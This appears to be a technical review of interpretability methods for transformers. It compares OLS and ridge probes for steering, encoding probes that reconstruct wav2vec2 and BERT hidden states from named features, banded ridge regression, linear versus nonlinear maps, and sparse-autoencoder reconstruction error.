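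The 26° angle between the ridge and DAS directions on Llama-2-7B is small for a space with 4096 dimensions, where two random directions are usually within about a degree of perpendicular. Interventions affected the ridge direction only through the choice of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grew, the ridge direction turned steadily away from OLS and towards DAS. On Llama-2-7B it was closest to DAS at the penalty with the lowest intervention loss, then turned away again at larger penalties.

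The DAS direction was the best for steering but poor for predicting birth year. Since birth year has a variance of 1 here, the errors correspond to an $R^2$ of 0.93 for OLS, 0.75 for ridge and 0.31 for DAS.

### Where the OLS weights went

Because OLS divides each covariance by the direction's variance, it can give very large weights to directions that hardly vary. In the toy model, 92% of the OLS probe's squared weight was on a single principal component with a standard deviation of about a billionth, which may be only rounding error. On Llama-2-7B, the weight was spread over many components, with most of it on ones that barely changed the output when swapped individually.

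A combination of such components might still have an effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore ran DAS again on Llama-2-7B, restricted to the 100 components with the largest OLS weights, which accounted for 35% of the squared weight. They found no direction that changed the output. A similar search in the toy model, covering more than 99.9% of the squared weight, also found none.

The ridge direction depends on how activations covary with the target, not only on how much they vary. In Llama-2-7B, the top principal component varies about 6700 times as much as the chosen ridge direction, which gives that component little weight. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the ridge weights become proportional to the activations' covariance with the target, so a direction uncorrelated with the target gets no weight however much it varies.

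This limit is also the direction of the OLS activation pattern, so the probe's direction approaches the pattern's as the penalty grows. But the intervention loss on Llama-2-7B rose again at large penalties, so the pattern was probably not the best direction for steering there. This may be because a high-variance component can have a sizeable covariance with birth year even when the correlation is weak. Swapping along the pattern would then also transfer unrelated differences between the two people.

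### Why test data exposed OLS on only one model

Held-out data would have been enough to reject the OLS probe on Llama-2-7B. In the earlier 80/20 split, it was less accurate than ridge on new prompts because many of its weights reflected chance covariances that did not recur.

On the toy model, OLS still predicted better than ridge even on held-out sequences, with an error of 0.00043 compared with 0.0049. The small covariances behind the OLS weights were also present in those sequences, so they helped prediction even though the network didn't use those directions. Emneby and colleagues don't say where these covariances came from.

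A variant of the heartbeat example shows how this can happen. Let $f$ be the property and $e$ a small error in the way the network stores it, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The hidden state has two coordinates,

$$x_1 = f + e, \qquad x_2 = 0.001\,e ,$$

and the network uses only $x_1$. OLS finds the weights (1, −1000), which recover $f$ exactly on any data. The probe's direction lies almost entirely along $x_2$. To raise the probe's output by 1, the steering formula changes $x_1$ by a millionth and $x_2$ by −0.001, so the network's output hardly changes.

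Ridge with $\lambda/n = 0.001$ gives weights of about (0.99, −0.01) instead. The $R^2$ drops from 1 to 0.99, but the probe now points along the coordinate that the network uses. Cross-validation would choose OLS here, because OLS predicts better. On the toy transformer, OLS also had lower held-out error than the ridge probe that could steer the model. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $\lambda$ by the effect of interventions.

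### How far the result goes

The intervention gave only partial control over Llama-2-7B. Its loss of 7.1 means a typical error of 2.7 decades. If the birth years were spread evenly over the century, a model that always output 4.5 would do only slightly worse, with a loss of 8.25. Some of the remaining loss may not be due to the direction, since even a perfect swap can't supply a birth year that isn't stored in the model.

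The agreement between ridge and DAS is also not fully independent, because both methods used intervention data, ridge to choose $\lambda$ and DAS to fit the direction. The researchers used interventions to choose the layer too. Choosing among a dozen penalties is unlikely to cause much overfitting, but the study doesn't report how well ridge would steer Llama-2-7B with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, as most researchers would do.

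The evidence comes from one language model and one property. The theory explains why OLS directions can fail, but it doesn't prove that ridge finds the directions a network uses. The theory also covers only numerical targets, while many probes are classifiers.

### OLS directions for changing molecules

In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) prefer OLS for steering. They trained a transformer to compress a molecule, written as a string of symbols, into a vector of 256 numbers and rebuild the string from it. They fitted OLS probes for chemical properties, moved the vectors of 50 molecules in the direction of each probe's weights, and decoded the results into new molecules. For six properties, including the number of heavy atoms and the polar surface area, the median value rose fairly steadily as the vectors moved farther.

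They object to ridge because its penalty may shrink or rotate the weight vector. Shrinking makes no difference here, because they rescale every direction to length 1 before using it. Rotation is a drawback only if the OLS direction steers better, which they did not test. They compared the two methods only on prediction, where ridge had the higher $R^2$ for all 14 properties, averaging 0.741 against 0.707 for OLS.

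Even that gap probably comes from some difference between the two sets of fits other than the penalty. With 635,522 training molecules and 256 coordinates, overfitting should lower the $R^2$ of OLS by less than 0.001, so a penalty could hardly raise it by 0.034.

The amount of data may explain why OLS directions worked on these molecules. There were about 2500 training rows per coordinate, compared with two for Llama-2-7B, so chance covariances had little influence on the weights. But more data doesn't help if the misleading covariances are real, as in the toy transformer.

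Good prediction didn't guarantee control over molecules either. In an earlier version of the molecule model, OLS predicted the fraction of saturated carbon atoms with an $R^2$ of 0.78. But moving along the probe's direction often left the decoded molecule unchanged for many steps and then changed it abruptly. Steering the same model with ridge directions would help show whether the probe or the model caused this.

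### Choosing the penalty by accuracy

Gao and colleagues also steer with probe weights, but in their method, RAPTOR, they use a logistic probe and choose its penalty by accuracy on validation data. They argue that a steering direction should be stable as well as accurate. To test this stability, they refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time, and measured the cosine similarity between the directions. The median similarity over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one.

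The difference between class averages, which is the OLS activation pattern, was even more stable, although its classification accuracy averaged over layers was about 7 points lower than RAPTOR's. But stability doesn't show that a direction is correct. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the weights on channels without signal were also stable.

RAPTOR's main steering result is weak evidence about the probe's direction. Gao and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if it pushed the probe's own probability above 0.9999, or below 0.0001 when steering away from a concept. They report 100% success on all four datasets in both directions. But adding $\alpha w/\|w\|$ to the hidden state changes the probe's weighted sum by $\alpha\|w\|$, so a large enough $\alpha$ reaches any target, even if the direction has no effect on the model's output.

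Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this measure doesn't guarantee good results in the generated text. They therefore had a language model rate texts generated from 100 neutral prompts about films, with the method used for each text hidden. RAPTOR controlled sentiment better than a competing method, with similar text quality. They did not compare different penalties in this test, so it remains unclear whether the most accurate probe is also the best for steering.

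### What a penalty can remove

Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularization doesn't make a decoder's weights interpretable, while Emneby and colleagues found that it made a probe's direction far more useful. The two results are compatible, because the penalty's effect depends on how much the noise-cancelling direction varies. In the variant with the faint coordinate, a small penalty removed the misleading weight at almost no cost. In the original heartbeat example, where the disturbance is strong, the ridge weights are proportional to

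$$\left(9 + \tfrac{\lambda}{n},\ -9\right) .$$

With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weight on the noise channel is still 99% as large as the weight on the signal channel. Raising $\lambda/n$ to 9 halves that ratio, but it also lowers the squared correlation between the probe's output and the signal from 1 to 0.31. No penalty can remove the misleading weight here without making the probe much worse, because that weight cancels the disturbance.

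A ridge direction is therefore less likely than an OLS direction to depend on tiny variations in the hidden state, but a large ridge weight still doesn't show where the network stores the property. The activation pattern is better suited to showing this, although it can also reflect correlated properties. A researcher has to intervene on the direction and measure the model's output to find out whether the network uses it, preferably with examples that weren't used to choose $\lambda$.

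## How well do named features reconstruct a transformer's hidden states?

Named features can explain most of the variance in the hidden states of some small transformers trained on artificial data, and in the upper layers of a speech model tuned to recognise speakers. For ordinary speech and text models, researchers have focused on which features contribute most, using encoding probes that predict the hidden state from the features. An encoding probe lets researchers compare the contributions of different features on one scale and can separate correlated features, but its results depend on how the researcher describes each feature.

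### Why reverse the probe?

Decoding scores for different properties have no common scale. Shen and colleagues fitted linear decoding probes to wav2vec2, a speech transformer with 12 layers whose tokens are short stretches of audio called frames. At the best layer for each property, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the phone, meaning the speech sound, with 70.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so common classes don't dominate it. These scores don't show that speakers matter more to the model than phones, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of classes. The best layers differ too:

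| Layer | Speaker, balanced accuracy (%) | Phone, balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| 6 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| 9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| 12 | 94.5 | 46.3 |

Comparing the two scores within one layer wouldn't help either, because a decoding probe can identify a property perfectly even if that property accounts for a tiny part of the hidden state's variance.

Correlated features can also make a decoding probe misleading. Suppose a hidden state stores only feature $a$, and feature $b$ has a correlation of 0.8 with it. A linear decoding probe for $b$ then reaches an $R^2$ of 0.64, although the model doesn't store $b$ separately. With enough data, an encoding probe that receives both features would predict the hidden state from $a$ alone and give $b$ a weight of zero. In a typical case, a decoding probe for grammatical categories may only be recognising words,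 because many words almost always belong to one category.

### Encoding models in neuroscience

Encoding models come from neuroscience. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* traces them back to Hubel and Wiesel, who recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex and found that each responded to particular features of an image, such as lines at a certain angle.

Brain scans later made this possible for the whole cortex. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in small volumes called voxels. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes how researchers have spent two decades predicting voxel activity from features of pictures, films, music and stories. They describe the stimulus at each moment by a set of features, which serves as a hypothesis about what a voxel represents. They then fit a ridge regression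 for every voxel and test it on held-out recordings.

Ridge regression is fast here because the matrix it inverts depends only on the features and the penalty. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) points out that the slow part of the calculation can be shared across all the voxels in a brain scan, typically about 100,000. It can also be shared across the 768 coordinates of a wav2vec2 hidden state.

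A frozen transformer produces the same hidden state every time it processes the same input. The variance that an encoding probe leaves unexplained therefore comes from information the features leave out, relationships a linear map can't express, or errors in estimating the weights. Brain recordings also contain noise, so neuroscientists repeat a stimulus to estimate how much of a voxel's variance any model could explain.

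### Fitting the probe and removing features

Shen and colleagues studied three versions of wav2vec2. One had learned from 960 hours of unlabelled audiobook recordings, another was tuned to transcribe speech, and they tuned the third themselves to identify speakers. They also studied BERT. They described each frame or token with up to five sets of features:

| Feature set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, including pitch and loudness |
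| Phonetics | The estimated probability of each phone at that moment |
| Speaker | One column per speaker, with 1 for the current speaker and 0 for the rest |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical link, depth in the syntax tree, depth of the whole tree, position in the sentence, sentence length |
| Lexicon | A fastText vector of 100 numbers for the word |

They took up to 15 frames from each recording, or 10 tokens for BERT, and left out silence. This gave about 230,000 rows for the speech models and 180,000 for BERT. For each layer, they fitted a ridge probe from all the features to the hidden state and measured its unexplained variance $U$ on test rows. (The quantity $1 - U$ is the reverse $R^2$ that Kutluozen and colleagues use to test for a linear world model.) They then removed a feature set $A$, chose the penalty again by cross-validation, refitted the probe and calculated the removal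 gap

$$\Delta_A = U_{\text{without } A} - U_{\text{all}} .$$

Repeating this with ten more random samples of frames and tokens hardly changed the gaps. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean gaps were less than 0.002 wide.

A removal gap measures only the variance that a feature set explains beyond what the other sets explain. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate, $h = a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1. If they are uncorrelated, removing either one leaves half of the variance unexplained, so each gap is 0.5. If their correlation is 0.8, each gap is only 0.1, because the remaining feature makes up for most of the loss. The other 80% of the variance appears in neither gap. Removing both features at once would reveal it, so Shen and colleagues also removed sets in pairs.

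### Speakers and phones

In both the original wav2vec2 and the version tuned for transcription, phonetic and acoustic features contributed more than speaker identity, although the original model's best decoding score for speakers was much higher. Tuning for transcription reduced the contribution of speaker identity. In the upper layers, it also made phonetic features contribute more and acoustic features less.

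The size of the feature sets can't explain this ranking, because the speaker set has roughly 250 columns, far more than the acoustic set. Each speaker has its own column, so a linear probe can fit any constant vector for each speaker, and a richer description of who is speaking couldn't improve the fit. The other features couldn't have replaced the speaker columns either. A linear classifier using acoustics and phonetics together identified the speaker only 7.1% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker.

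The model tuned to identify speakers showed the opposite ranking in its upper layers. From about layer 7 onwards, removing the acoustic or phonetic columns made almost no difference, while removing the speaker columns left nearly all the variance unexplained. The full probe explained most of the variance in layers 9 to 12, and the speaker columns can only supply one vector per speaker, so the hidden states there must have been nearly the same for every frame of a speaker's voice. A decoding probe still identified phones from these layers better than chance, so some phonetic information survived in a very small share of the variance.

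This reversal may depend on the recordings. Shen and colleagues tuned the model on the same 100-hour collection they used for the probes, so it had already learned to tell these speakers apart. Another speaker-identification model, tuned on different recordings, looked much like the original wav2vec2. Shen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar recordings or a different tuning procedure could explain the difference. Testing their model on new speakers would help separate these explanations.

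### Words and grammar

In BERT and in both the original and the transcription model, removing either the word vectors or the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance. Removing the word vectors increased it more, and both increases were largest in BERT. Shen and colleagues conclude that these models encode syntactic information beyond what the lexical features explain.

Some of that information may not be about grammar. The syntax set includes the word's position and the sentence's length, which the word vectors can hardly predict ($R^2$ of 0.012 and 0.009). BERT adds a position vector to each token's input embedding, so its hidden states would probably depend on position even if it had learned no grammar. Removing only the position and length columns would show how much of the syntax gap they account for.

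The word vectors are also an incomplete control for word identity. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from them with 62.8% accuracy, which is low if most words nearly always have the same part of speech. Part-of-speech labels may therefore add information about word identity that the probe can't get from the vectors, and the syntax gap would include the effect of that information. A column for each common word, like the columns for speakers, would be a stronger control.

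### Feature sets of unequal size

Removing a feature set also reduces the number of inputs, which could affect the fit by itself. Shen and colleagues checked this by shuffling the set's rows instead, which keeps the columns but breaks their connection with the hidden states. The unexplained variance was almost the same either way in both models they checked, the original and the speaker-tuned wav2vec2. A large difference was unlikely, because fitting 100 useless columns on 184,000 training rows should increase the unexplained variance by only about 0.05% of its value.

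A larger feature set also has an advantage because it describes its property in more detail. To measure this advantage, they reduced the word vectors from 100 numbers to their leading principal components and refitted the probe on the original wav2vec2. With 25 components, the same as the number of acoustic features, the lexical gap averaged about 57% of its full size. With 10, it averaged about 29%. Words could therefore rank above syntax partly because they were described by 100 numbers, while syntax was described by a smaller set of labels and counts.

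Keeping only the leading components of the word vectors matches the number of columns, but these are the components along which the vectors vary most, and the transformer may depend more on others. Phone probabilities also explained more of the hidden states than a single label for the most likely phone, although both describe the same sound. A removal gap therefore depends on how a property is described, and a better description could change the property's rank.

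Comparing the same feature set across models avoids most of this problem, and Shen and colleagues consider such comparisons more reliable. For example, they found that tuning for transcription increased the lexical and syntactic gaps in wav2vec2, as well as in larger versions of wav2vec2 and HuBERT, another speech model.

Another control is to use random sets of features. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, predicted brain activity from features that sparse autoencoders had found in language models. They compared the semantic features with random sets matched for either number of features or total variance. The semantic features predicted brain activity much better than the variance-matched sets, so their advantage didn't come from variance alone. This control needs a large pool of features to draw from, such as the 16,000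 or more per layer that Guo and colleagues had, so a researcher with only five hand-made sets can't use it.

### A separate penalty for each feature set

The ridge penalty also shrinks the weights of unequal sets by different amounts. The column for a speaker who provides 0.4% of the frames has a variance of about 0.004, while a standardised pitch column has a variance of 1. With 184,000 rows and $\lambda = 1000$, $\lambda/n$ is about 0.0054. If the columns are nearly uncorrelated, ridge keeps 99.5% of the OLS weight on pitch but only about 42% of the weight on the speaker. The penalty would make speaker identity look less important because of how the researcher coded it.

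Standardising the columns fixes this difference in scale, but the best penalty also depends on how many features a set contains, how correlated they are and how well they predict the target. Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore recommend banded ridge regression, which gives each set its own penalty. For feature sets $X_1, \ldots, X_m$, it minimises

$$\Bigl\| y - \sum_i X_i w_i \Bigr\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i \|w_i\|^2 ,$$

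and cross-validation chooses all the penalties together. Ordinary ridge software can fit this model. If a researcher divides every column of $X_i$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ and sets the penalty strength to 1, the predictions are the same. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) uses banded ridge to combine speech features of different kinds and dimensions.

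When a set of features doesn't help prediction, cross-validation can choose a penalty so large that the set has almost no effect. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched films in a scanner. Features describing the meaning of a scene predicted activity in low-level visual areas. This doesn't show that those areas represent meaning, because meaning and motion are correlated in natural films. When the researchers fitted the meaning and motion features together with banded ridge, the fit gave almost no weight to meaning in the low-level areas, or to motion in the areas that respond to meaning.

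This selection isn't always reliable. If two sets contain the same information, the data don't favor either one, and the choice may depend on small details of the fitting procedure. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) notes that banded ridge can also keep a set that helps on validation data but lowers the test score. Searching for penalties also takes more computation as sets are added. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) tries 18 values for each of two sets, or 324 combinations. Five sets would require about 1.9 million. To avoid searching a full grid, Dupré la Tour and colleagues use random search or gradient descent.

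Banded ridge would probably change little in the experiments on wav2vec2 and BERT, where the probes had hundreds of rows for every column and a weak penalty was enough. It matters more for brain recordings, such as a dataset that Dupré la Tour and colleagues analyse, which has 22 feature sets but only 3572 training samples. Separate penalties also can't remove the advantage of a more detailed description, because a vector of 100 numbers can still contain more about a word than one of 25.

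Nor do separate penalties decide how to divide the variance that correlated sets share. Calculating every unique and shared part for five sets would take 31 regressions. Dupré la Tour and colleagues propose a cheaper method, the product measure, which splits the joint prediction $\hat y$ into the parts $\hat y_i = X_i w_i$ and gives set $i$ the share

$$\tilde R_i^2 = \frac{\sum_t \hat y_{i,t}\,(2y_t - \hat y_t)}{\sum_t y_t^2} ,$$

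where $y$ has mean 0. The shares add up to the full $R^2$. In the example with $h = a + b$, each feature gets 0.5 whatever their correlation, while the removal gaps shrink from 0.5 to 0.1 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8. A share can be negative, however, if a feature mainly serves to cancel part of another.

### Small transformers with known structure

With artificial data, researchers can name every variable behind a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, generated sentences of 32 tokens from a binary tree. A root symbol produces two symbols according to fixed random rules, each of those produces two more, and so on for five levels. The tree contains 63 symbols, including the tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer transformer to predict the next token and then used OLS to reconstruct its hidden states from all 63 symbols at once.

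In the first layer, the parent of the first two tokens accounted for 99.1% of the variance in the hidden state at the second token. The model needs no other information about the pair, because the tokens affect the rest of the sentence only through their parent. In the third layer, the symbol above the first eight tokens accounted for 82.5% of the variance at the eighth token. At some later positions, the symbol's share was about 10% or less, although a linear probe could still decode the symbol with an $R^2$ of about 1.

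The experiment also shows how correlated variables inflate decoding scores. Wherever the hidden state encoded a symbol's children, a linear probe could predict the symbol with an $R^2$ of 0.11 to 0.23. If the hidden state depends only on one child, a joint regression of the state on parent and child gives the parent no weight, because the parent adds nothing to the prediction. Even with every symbol in the tree as a predictor, the linear reconstruction left 30–50% of the variance unexplained at most positions in the fourth layer. This unexplained variance depends on combinations of symbols that a sum of separate contributions can't express.

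*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares both directions of probing on even smaller transformers, with one or two layers. These models learned to predict the next move in random walks on a grid, where each walk had to end at a given point after 20 steps. To predict the rest of a walk, a model needs only the current position $(x, y)$ and the number of steps taken, $t$.

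After the first attention block, the three features $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$ reconstructed the hidden states with an $R^2$ of 0.86 to 0.99. The hidden states had at least 32 coordinates, so three features accounted for most of their variance. The attention head produced these features by averaging the moves so far with almost equal weights. The fit was much worse after the MLP block, which turned the position into predictions suited to each kind of walk.

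Recurrent networks trained on the same walks predicted the next move about equally well. Linear probes also decoded the three features from their hidden states almost perfectly, except in the smallest networks. But the features reconstructed those hidden states with an $R^2$ of only 0.48 to 0.79. The recurrent networks also tracked the position, but their hidden states contained more variation that the three features didn't capture.

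Before fitting the encoding probes, the researchers averaged the hidden states of all walks that had reached the same point after the same number of steps, so these reconstruction scores apply to the averages. Averaging removes variation that the three features can't explain, such as the effect of move order, so scores for individual hidden states would be lower. The reported scores therefore aren't comparable with those of Shen and colleagues, who predicted each frame separately.

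### Variance and importance

A removal gap measures how much of the hidden state's variance depends on a feature, but later layers may make little use of a large signal or amplify a small one. For example, Emneby and colleagues changed the birth decade that Llama-2-7B predicted by swapping values along a ridge direction that accounts for less than 0.02% of the hidden state's variance.

Simple features may also take up more variance than complex ones that matter just as much. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that methods favouring high-variance features can miss others that are important to the computation. *Representation biases* (2025) compares networks trained on easy tasks with networks trained on hard ones. The hidden states of an easy-task network matched those of the hard-task networks better than the hard-task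 networks matched each other, even though only the hard-task networks solved the hard tasks.

$R^2$ also depends on how a researcher combines the coordinates. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate with variance 100 and another with variance 1, and the features explain all of the second and none of the first. Summing the squared errors over both coordinates gives an $R^2$ of 1/101, or about 0.01. Calculating $R^2$ for each coordinate and averaging, as scikit-learn does by default, gives 0.5. With the first method, a few high-variance coordinates can determine the score, while the second counts every coordinate equally, including those that hardly vary.

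The small phonetic gap in the speaker-tuned wav2vec2 therefore doesn't show that the model identifies speakers without using phonetic information. A researcher could test whether it uses that information by removing the phone-encoding directions from the hidden states and measuring how much the model's speaker predictions change.

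## What is gained and lost by keeping the reconstruction linear?

A linear encoding probe gives each feature a fixed effect on the hidden state, whatever the values of the other features. This makes the fit easy to interpret, but the probe can't express effects that curve or depend on combinations of features. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear probe might reconstruct hidden states with lower error, but they chose ridge regression because it is easier to interpret and standard in probing research. How much this limitation matters depends on how much of the error comes from the linear form, and on whether including the missing effects would change the ranking of the features.

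### Two sources of error

Let $x$ be the hidden state and $y$ the named features. The best prediction that any map can make from the features is $m(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$, the average hidden state of all tokens with those feature values. If $\ell(y)$ is the best linear prediction, its error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \ell(y)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - m(y)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|m(y) - \ell(y)\|^2 .$$

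There is no cross term because $x - m(y)$ averages to zero for every value of $y$, so it is uncorrelated with $m(y) - \ell(y)$, which depends only on $y$. The first part is variance that no map from the features can explain, so only better features can reduce it. The second part is the extra error from requiring the map to be linear.

A nonlinear probe's test error is an upper estimate of the first part, because a probe fitted on limited data won't match $m(y)$ exactly. The gap in test error between a linear and a nonlinear probe therefore tends to underestimate how much error the restriction to linear probes adds.

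Pairs of tokens that share all their feature values give a more direct estimate of the first part. Every map must give both tokens the same prediction, so half the average squared distance between their hidden states estimates this part without fitting a map. This works for categories such as speaker and part of speech, but measurements such as pitch almost never repeat exactly.

### Categories, curves and combinations

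For a single categorical feature with one column per value, a linear probe can predict the average hidden state for each value, and no nonlinear map can do better. The same is true of a single yes/no feature.

A linear probe can miss much of a numerical feature's effect on the representation. For example, if a coordinate holds the square of a feature distributed symmetrically around zero, the probe explains none of that coordinate's variance. The syntax set of Shen and colleagues included four numerical features, such as a word's position, and their probe could fit only linear effects of these. This may have made syntax look less important relative to features coded as categories, such as speakers.

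A linear probe can't capture interactions between categories either. A probe for speakers and phones adds one vector for the speaker and one for the phone, so the difference between "s" and "a" must be the same vector for every speaker, even one with a lisp. With 250 speakers and 40 phones, the probe has 290 vectors to describe 10,000 combinations.

### A product of two features

Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state is

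$$x = y_1 + y_2 + y_1 y_2 ,$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. The coordinate is 3 when both features are +1 and −1 in the other three cases, so it detects one combination of the features.

The three terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A linear probe recovers $y_1 + y_2$ and leaves 1/3 of the variance unexplained, while a probe that can multiply leaves none. Without $y_2$, the best prediction for both probes is $y_1$, which leaves 2/3 unexplained. Removing $y_2$ thus raises the unexplained share by 1/3 for the linear probe and by 2/3 for the nonlinear probe. Removing $y_1$ has the same effect.

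The linear removal gaps add up to 2/3, which is the linear probe's $R^2$. The nonlinear gaps add up to 4/3, more than the total variance, because each includes the whole product term. When features are uncorrelated, the linear gaps therefore divide the explained variance among the features without overlap, while nonlinear gaps can count the same variance more than once.

The linear probe is also easier to describe, because switching $y_1$ from −1 to +1 raises its prediction by 2 whatever the value of $y_2$. But the true change is 4 when $y_2$ is +1 and 0 when it is −1, so the probe's 2, the average, is wrong for every token.

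### When the ranking of features survives

Shen and colleagues interpret a larger removal gap as a larger relative contribution, however much variance the full probe leaves unexplained. This is reasonable when the unexplained variance comes from something unrelated to the features. Suppose $x = 2y_1 + y_2 + e$, where $e$ is independent of both features and has variance 45. The probe explains only 10% of the variance and the removal gaps are only 0.08 and 0.02, but their ratio is 4 to 1, as it would be without $e$.

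With just two independent yes/no features, the ranking survives an interaction as well. A nonlinear probe adds the variance of the product to both gaps, so the larger one stays larger. With three features the ranking can reverse. For

$$x = y_1 + 2\,y_2 y_3 ,$$

the linear removal gaps are 0.2, 0 and 0, so $y_1$ appears to be the only feature that matters. The nonlinear gaps are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The linear probe leaves 80% of the variance unexplained here, just as it would if that 80% had nothing to do with the features.

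The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Shen and colleagues found that tuning wav2vec2 for transcription made its hidden states somewhat harder to reconstruct, even though words and grammar contributed more. A linear probe can't show whether tuning added information that the features don't describe or made the hidden states depend more on combinations of features.

### Comparisons on brain recordings

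Most comparisons of linear and nonlinear encoding models come from neuroscience, where the features are often a neural network's activations. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) gives the field's usual reasons for choosing ridge: it is simple and easy to interpret, and its penalty helps with noisy recordings. The last reason matters less for a frozen transformer because its hidden states contain no measurement noise.

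Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, tested what a nonlinear map would change. The study used brain scans of five people looking at photographs of objects, and activations from three vision networks shown the same photographs. Ridge maps predicted both the scans and the activations from image embeddings. Kamitani then asked whether a change between images, such as from an object to an animal, has the same effect on a vision network when predicted directly as when predicted through the brain. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and a score of 1 means agreement at chance level.

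When Kamitani replaced the ridge maps with a neural network with 128 hidden units, the correlation between predicted and actual values rose by 0.12 to 0.14 on average. The ordering of the types of change stayed the same in the two combinations of brain region and network layer chosen as representative. Kamitani therefore kept ridge, which is more interpretable, but did not conclude that nonlinearity is irrelevant.

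The check covered only one person and one vision network, AlexNet. The agreement score for changes between living and non-living things also shifted by up to 0.30 in some combinations. That score averaged 0.39 in the main analysis, versus 0.52 for the next-best type of change, so a shift that large could alter the order elsewhere.

Other studies disagree about whether nonlinear maps predict brain activity better than linear ones. In *LaVCa* (2025), none of the nonlinear networks outperformed ridge. The nonlinear networks could outperform linear layers trained by gradient descent, so part of ridge's advantage came from its exact solution. *Mind the Gap* (2025) argues that aligning brains with language models requires nonlinear maps. One of its controls is a neural network with the activation functions removed, which still compresses its inputs but is linear in them. Comparing it with the full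 network separates the benefit of nonlinearity from the benefit of compression.

### Similar scores can hide nonlinearity

*Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two four-layer encoding models that differed only in their activation functions. Both predicted brain responses to photographs from the 768-number embeddings of CLIP, an image network. The two models predicted well in much the same voxels. Their $R^2$ values correlated across voxels at 0.82 or higher in every visual region examined, and the correlation was lowest in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

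Gao and colleagues concluded that comparing $R^2$ can't show how nonlinear the brain's responses are. CLIP has already transformed the image nonlinearly, so a linear map from its embeddings can represent a highly nonlinear function of the image. Named features also vary in how much computation went into them. Word vectors and phone probabilities are the results of extensive computation, while a word's position is a plain number. Restricting an encoding probe to a linear map may therefore lose little with features like word vectors and much more with features like word position.

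They propose looking at the slopes of the fitted nonlinear model instead. These slopes form the Jacobian, a table of how much each predicted response changes with each input. In a linear model, the Jacobian is the same for every image. Gao and colleagues measured how far each image's Jacobian lies from the average, then took the standard deviation of these distances. By this measure, responses were closest to linear in V1 and became more nonlinear in later visual areas.

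The measure can miss nonlinearity. If a response equals $|t|$ and $t$ is spread evenly around zero, the slopes are −1 and 1 and their average is 0. Every slope is 1 away from the average, so the standard deviation of the distances is 0, the same as for a linear model. The distances are unlikely to be exactly equal with 768 inputs, but the average distance would be a safer measure. Any measure of this kind also describes the fitted model, which may have missed some of the true curvature or added curvature that isn't there.

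### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct hidden states linearly, but from features they learn themselves. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what these reconstructions leave out. They took about 247,000 hidden states each from Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Gemma 2. For each autoencoder, they used OLS to predict the reconstruction error (the hidden state minus its reconstruction) from the hidden state.

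This linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. The predictable part is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, autoencoders with more features had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same when the number of features active at once was fixed. If this trend continues, larger autoencoders will not remove the nonlinear error.

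An autoencoder can produce nonlinear error even when the hidden states have no nonlinear structure, because it uses a nonlinear rule to determine which features are active. Suppose the hidden state is a single feature strength $z$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder outputs $z$ when it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A straight line in $z$ explains only 20% of the error's variance, so the other 80% would count as nonlinear error.

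Engels and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They kept the learned directions but used a slower search to choose the active features and their strengths. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so it doesn't seem to come mainly from poorly chosen features or strengths. However, the search was limited to as many active features as the autoencoder, so it still had to omit many weak ones.

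A new autoencoder trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance in that error unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on linear error. Its features were also slightly harder to interpret. This fits the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered linear features, but the differences are small.

Training autoencoders on a narrower range of text can reduce the linearly predictable part of their error. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 only on medical text. These explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones, and a linear map could predict less of their remaining error. Much of the linearly predictable error in general-purpose autoencoders may therefore come from specialised features that they lacked the capacity to learn.

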